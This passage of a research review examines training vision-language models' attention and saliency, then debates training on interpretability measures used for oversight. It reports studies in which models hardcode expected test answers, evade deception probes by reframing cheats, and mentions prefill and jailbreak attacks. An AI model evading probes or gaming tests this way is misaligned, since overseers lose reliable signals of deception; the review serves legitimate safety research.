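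Gong and colleagues also tested interpretability. On held-out questions, the share of saliency inside the box was 19.3% for the original model, 25.3% after GRPO without the saliency reward and 30.1% with the full method. The map's highest point fell inside the box for 24.5%, 32.6% and 38.6% of the questions, respectively. Twelve volunteers rated ten of the maps at 4.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.6 for the original model's maps.

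These are measures of plausibility, and the first is the training reward itself, computed on new images. Gong and colleagues did show that their map is fairly faithful by deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring how much less likely the model's own output became. The map did better than raw attention on all three image collections, but the test used a model that had not gone through saliency training.

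In one experiment, Gong and colleagues did intervene on the trained model's input, adding weaker or stronger noise to either the foreground or the background of each image. Their figures can be read in more than one way, but stronger noise does more harm on only one reading. On that reading, foreground noise lowered the trained model's accuracy by 16.4 points when weaker and 25.5 when stronger, and the original model's by 10.0 and 20.3. The trained model therefore seems to rely more on the foreground. Background noise lowered its accuracy by 8.0 and 15.4 points and the original model's by 6.9 and 15.4, so it was not less sensitive to the background, contrary to what the paper reports. The comparison also leaves out the model trained by GRPO without the saliency reward, so ordinary GRPO could have produced the change.

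### Changing the text instead of the attention

The accuracy gain shrank in a replication. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026) trained the newer Qwen3-VL-8B with the same method and tested it on 25 benchmarks. The average score was 63.6 with Gong and colleagues' reward and 63.5 without any saliency reward. On SalBench the reward still helped, but by 2.9 points instead of 7.2.

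Berger and colleagues proposed a different target: the objects mentioned in the response. For each statement about the image, such as "there is a red car on the left", a separate model draws boxes around the objects mentioned. The reward is higher when two chosen attention heads attend to those boxes while the model being trained writes the statement. No person has to mark the relevant region, and the model can follow any line of reasoning. This raised the average to 64.3.

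Berger and colleagues then checked how the model had earned the reward. Its responses had shrunk from 230 to 150 tokens, and its statements referred to larger regions of the image, which attention can fall inside more easily. To separate changes in attention from changes in the text, they fed the same 200 pieces of reasoning to the model before and after training. In the two rewarded heads, the share of visual attention inside the boxes was 46.2% both times. Averaged over all the heads in that layer, it rose from 61.2% to 62.1%, a statistically significant but small change.

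So the model mostly learned to write about what it was already attending to. This may still help a reader, because the text and the heat map agree more often, but it differs from what a supervised attention loss does. It also makes Gong and colleagues' scores harder to interpret, because they computed each model's saliency maps on its own responses. The improvement could come from the text, the attention or both.

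### Attention as the policy

Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Attention Learning*, use neither boxes nor a saliency score. The reward depends only on the answer and its format, and the change is in how the model learns from it. Besides adjusting the probabilities of the tokens, training adjusts the attention that went with them:

attention loss = average over tokens t of Aₜ × D(pₜ, pₜ,old)

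Here pₜ is the current attention from generated token t to all earlier tokens, averaged over the heads of the last layer. pₜ,old is the same attention at the time the model generated the response. D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69. Training adds this loss to the usual GRPO loss with a weight λ.

Suppose a response gave two image regions weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the first updates moved them to 0.6 and 0.4, a divergence of about 0.006. The loss pulls the weights back towards 0.7 and 0.3 if the response had a positive advantage, and pushes them further away if the advantage was negative.

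However, the loss cannot start a change in attention. Its gradient is zero when the current and old attention are identical, whatever the advantage, as the paper's derivation implies. The loss only resists or reinforces changes that the GRPO loss has begun, so it has an effect only if training makes several updates on the same responses. For good responses, it resists changes in attention.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about images and videos. The table shows average scores on seven image benchmarks and seven video benchmarks. It excludes an eighth image benchmark, which uses a different scale.

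| Li and colleagues | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| GRPO | 61.7 | 59.5 |
| GRPO with attention loss | 64.7 | 60.8 |
| The same, without written reasoning | 63.2 | 60.9 |

The attention loss beat GRPO on all eight image benchmarks and six of the seven video ones. On images, GRPO made the original model worse, which accounts for part of the attention loss's three-point advantage. Compared with the original model, the attention loss gained 1.7 points on images and 1.8 on videos. Its advantage over GRPO grew with image resolution. On V*, which asks about small details in large images, the advantage rose from 1.6 points at the lowest resolution to 6.3 at the highest.

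Removing the written reasoning from both training stages did not hurt the video results but lowered the image results by 1.5 points. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the attention loss helps on its own. They did not train a model with neither written reasoning nor the attention loss, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

In another experiment, they trained the model to match the attention of a larger model with 32 billion parameters. Adding this to ordinary distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's output probabilities, raised the score on V* from 68.1 to 72.3.

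All of these results measure task accuracy. Li and colleagues did not test whether training made the attention agree better with people's judgements or with what the model used. The loss gives no particular reason to expect either improvement, because it favours whatever attention accompanied a right answer, even if that attention had nothing to do with the answer.

Two related methods use attention to decide which tokens get credit for a good response, though neither rewards the attention itself. *VAttnPO* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares the visual attention at each token with the model's attention when it is given the correct answer. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses attention to rescale each token's advantage in text-only models.

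### Random regions as a control

Random marks often worked as well as human ones in supervised training, and a similar result has appeared in reinforcement learning. In *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026) rewarded models for attending to the parts of a physics diagram that aren't white. This raised the 7-billion-parameter Molmo 2's average score on three sets of physics questions from 0.107 to 0.115. When random regions were used instead, the scores were between 0.114 and 0.121.

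The attention map's content affected the results. When Lilienthal and colleagues added noise to the map before scoring it, the average score fell to between 0.048 and 0.066, well below the score without any attention reward. Rewarding the model for noise evidently disrupts learning, but this does not show what the model learns from the intact reward. Lilienthal and colleagues advise against reading the resulting maps as faithful explanations.

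Gong and colleagues did not train with random boxes. Berger and colleagues came closer by using a fixed rectangle in the centre of every image. This gave an average of 63.4, no better than training without a saliency reward, and boxes based on the question instead of the response gave 63.3. Their gain of 0.8 points therefore seems to depend on matching the boxes to the text, although each figure apparently comes from a single training run.

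*Faithful-MR1* (2026) bases part of its reward on an intervention. It hides the relevant region of the image and finds the response tokens whose probabilities change most. A response gets an extra reward if its answer is right and these tokens attend to the image more than twice as much as the other tokens do. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method averaged 51.3% over seven benchmarks, against 47.9% for GRPO, but it also includes a supervised attention loss, so the reward may account for only part of the gain. Hiding the region identifies the tokens that depend on it, but the reward counts their attention to any part of the image.

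## Should a measure used for oversight also be a training target?

The losses and rewards above train a network to do well on a measure of its own internal computation. Many AI safety researchers object to this because they want to use such measures for oversight, for example to find out whether a model that gives acceptable answers is deceptive. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz named the practice "the Most Forbidden Technique" and advised developers to train only on a model's final output. Byrnes (2026) quotes both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. He agrees with them about language models but argues that other designs might avoid the problem.

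### The argument applied to attention

The objection has three premises:

1. A network can improve its score on the measure without changing the behaviour that the overseer cares about.
2. Training finds such a change more easily than it finds a change in the behaviour.
3. After training, the overseer has no other measure that would reveal the difference.

If all three hold, a good score stops being evidence. Suppose that 80% of the networks that rely on a shortcut attend to it, as do 10% of the other networks. A network that doesn't rely on the shortcut is then 4.5 times as likely to have a clean attention map, meaning one that avoids the shortcut, as a network that does (90% against 20%). If an attention loss gives every network a clean map, that ratio falls to 1 and the map no longer helps to tell the two kinds of network apart. The loss may have stopped some networks from relying on the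 shortcut, but the map can't show which ones.

A network has many ways to change its attention without changing what it relies on, as the guided sentiment classifiers of Ferreira and colleagues did. This is the easier change when the loss covers only one layer's attention. But a strictly enforced loss on a map of the whole network did change what the classifiers relied on, so the second premise isn't always true.

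The third premise holds if the overseer is a developer who shows users a heat map and checks nothing else, but it fails if the developer also removes words from the input and checks whether the prediction changes.

Training on attention also risks less than training on a better oversight tool would, because ordinary attention was already noisy evidence. The objection applies more strongly to training on a good probe, a small classifier that detects a property such as deception from a network's internal activations. With attention, the greater danger may be that people trust a map more after training because it looks tidier.

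### How the gradient reaches the measure

Let h be the activations, M the measure and θ the network's parameters. If M is a penalty in the loss, its gradient is

λ × ∂M/∂h × ∂h/∂θ

The factor ∂M/∂h gives the direction to move the activations to lower the penalty on the same text. The supervised attention losses in earlier sections all work this way, even with a stop-gradient on the target, because the gradient still passes through the attention weights.

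In reinforcement learning, the measure enters only through a response's advantage A, and the update is proportional to

A × ∂ log p(response)/∂θ

where p is the probability of the response. No term contains the measure's derivative. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review on the forum LessWrong, credits the proof to Taufeeque and colleagues in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. If a deception probe gives one response a score of 0.9 and another 0.1, the update makes the second response more likely. A differentiated penalty would also push the model to produce the first response with activations that score lower.

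Activations can still drift as the parameters change, which may make a probe on the model being trained inaccurate. To keep this from affecting the reward, a developer can run the finished response through a frozen copy of the original model and apply the probe there. The score then depends only on the text, so training can fool the probe only by changing what the model writes.

This fits the result of Berger and colleagues, whose saliency reward changed the text much more than the attention. But a frozen copy is of little use for improving explanations, because scoring attention on the copy would reward text that attracts well-placed attention in the original model, whatever the trained model attends to. The safeguard suits training meant to change behaviour, such as reducing false statements.

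Byrnes proposes a stronger separation, modelled on the human brain. He argues that people feel compassion partly because their reward system responds to their beliefs about a friend's suffering, yet the reward doesn't directly rewrite those beliefs. An AI with separate parts for beliefs and desires could work similarly, with the interpretability tool reading the beliefs and the reward updating only the desires. Byrnes concedes that such a system would still repeat a deceptive plan that the tool failed to detect. Language models have no such division, and an attention loss does the opposite, since it directly changes the attention weights it measures.

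### Probes as rewards

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes to reduce hallucinations (false factual claims). They trained the probes on labels from a language model with web search. One probe locates factual claims in a response, and another classifies them as true or false. When the second probe flags a claim as false, the model being trained writes a correction or retraction, and two more probes grade it. These grades are the reward, and the probes run on a frozen copy of that model.

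Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* reports 58% fewer hallucinations for Gemma-3-12B-IT on 999 held-out prompts, with no loss on standard benchmarks. That figure includes the effect of probes and corrections running alongside the model, with the best of 32 corrections chosen each time. About 10 points come from the trained model making fewer false claims, 35 from later text that no longer builds on an uncorrected error, and 12.5 from the corrections themselves. Monitoring and corrections reduced hallucinations by about 31% in the untrained model, which means that much of the benefit didn't require training on the probes.

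The result for oversight is more encouraging, because the probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, and using them to choose among corrections still improved the results. Goodfire concludes that changing the behaviour was easier than changing the representations. The LessWrong review adds that a model can easily earn the reward honestly here, by stating what it knows and admitting ignorance otherwise, which is a reason to expect this result.

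Taufeeque and colleagues, as the review describes their work, tested a harder case, in which a model had to write a Python function and could see the test that would grade it. Because of a penalty on length, the model earned the most reward by writing the expected answer directly into the code. Over training, the AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC fell even without a penalty from a probe, and adding one didn't make the drop larger. A new probe trained on this task detected the cheating perfectly, so the information was still there in a different form.

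Some models also learned to evade the probes through their text, such as by presenting the cheat as good engineering or admitting it after the graded code. The probes gave these responses low scores even when the original model processed them, so running the probes on a frozen copy would not have caught them. Stronger penalties for deception and for moving away from the original model's outputs made honest solutions much more likely. With both penalties high enough, honest models passed as many tests as models trained with no incentive to cheat. Prasad and colleagues took a different precaution by multiplying the probe reward by another model's ratings of whether the text was legible and on topic.

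The risk is greater when no honest response can earn the reward. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for harmful responses that escaped a probe. When they fed identical responses to the original and trained models, about 30% of the evasion remained, so the activations must have changed even though no gradient had passed through the probe. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* therefore leaves open whether probe rewards would cause more drift on tasks where honest solutions are hard to find.

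Even an accurate probe can be a bad training target. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe*, trained a small language model on arithmetic puzzles, with a reward for correct answers. This training raised the AUC of a probe for correct solutions from 0.912 to 0.982. When they added the same probe to the reward, performance collapsed. The probe's accuracy had been measured on responses the model ordinarily wrote, but training on the probe can lead the model to write different ones.

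### Training attention for behaviour

Language models often change their answers because of a cue in the prompt, such as "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training teaches a model to respond to the prompt with the cue as it would without it. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, introduced a version that trains attention, with the loss

loss = average of D(α_clean, α_altered)

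over all layers, heads and tokens shared by the two prompts. D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The clean attention comes from the original model, so the target is fixed, but the gradient passes straight through the attention on the altered prompt. The frozen model supplies the target here, whereas in Goodfire's method it supplies the measurement.

AttCT trains attention to improve the model's answers, so nobody needs to read the resulting attention map. Gautam and colleagues compared it with training on the output text (BCT), on the vectors passed between layers (ACT) and on activations inside the feed-forward networks (MLPCT). On one test of susceptibility to cues, where the original model scores 1 and lower is better, AttCT scored 0.019 and MLPCT 0.19, both much better than BCT. ACT did best on another such test. AttCT also made the largest gains against jailbreaks, which are prompts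 designed to get around a model's refusals, though its lead over ACT was within the margin of error.

BCT did better on other threats. In a prefill attack, someone writes the first words of the model's response, such as "Yes, absolutely", to make it continue with harmful content. BCT completely removed the effect of these attacks, while AttCT gave no meaningful protection. Gautam and colleagues explain that tokens before the prefill can't attend to it, so their attention is the same with or without the attack, and the loss has nothing to correct. Gemma models also start to write as if distressed after a user repeatedly rejects their answers. BCT nearly eliminated this, but AttCT, ACT and MLPCT made it worse.

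*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) later reported results less favourable to AttCT. It compared AttCT, ACT, BCT and a reinforcement learning method, RMCT, on two models, using the same training data for every method. RMCT rewards a model for giving the cued answer about as often with the cue as without it. On Gemma-2-2B, AttCT removed just under half of the cases in which a wrong cue changed a right answer, while BCT and RMCT removed at least three quarters. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMCT removed nearly all of them and BCT removed the fewest, though the gap between BCT and AttCT could be due to chance.

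None of the methods taught the models to distinguish correct cues from wrong ones. Cues that named the correct answer lost about as much influence as those that named a wrong one, as expected from a loss that is lowest when the model ignores the cue. The training cues all came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the cues to the end of the prompt, AttCT and ACT removed less than a tenth of the errors.

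They also examined a small group of attention heads that carry the cue to the answer. Some attend to the cued letter, and others pass its effect on. The trained models still used these heads. Resetting the whole group to its activity on the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by cues, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. In Gemma, attention from the heads that read the cue fell by only 11% to 14% after AttCT or ACT. For both methods, most of the improvement came from earlier layers.

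After AttCT, overseers can rely less on low attention to a cue as a sign that the cue has no influence, because the loss rewards low attention whether or not the influence remains. Resetting the heads gives better evidence, because it changes the computation and no loss had trained the models to pass that test.

### Keeping some measures out of training

Both sides can accept the LessWrong review's rule that developers who train on some measures should keep others only for checking. Following this rule makes the objection's third premise false, provided that the measures don't fail together. Attention rollout would be a poor check on a model with trained attention, because it is computed from the same attention weights. Replacing words in the input is a better check, and so is an attribution method that doesn't use attention. Developers can also hold back probes that read other layers or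 learned from different data, and train new probes after the model's training ends.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* adds two restrictions. Developers should train on an interpretability tool only once, because bad behaviours that the tool misses would accumulate over repeated rounds. They should also run evaluations on the model as it was before that training. This keeps the training from undermining the tool, but the results may not hold for the newer version that people use.

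Using a check to choose among models also optimizes for that check, even if it never enters a loss. In *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a program could, without any training, pick actions that scored much higher on a reward built from a robot controller's internal features, but the robot didn't succeed more often.

The pressure from selection is easier to estimate, though. Suppose that 20% of training runs produce a model that relies on the right words, and that a held-out check passes all of these and 10% of the others. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes will end up with a good one 71% of the time (20 out of every 28 that pass). That is much better than 20%, but the remaining 29% risk of a bad model is nearly three times the check's 10% error rate. The calculation also assumes that this error rate stays the same, which may not hold once the check becomes part of the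 loss. Developers who report a passed check should therefore report how many models they tried.
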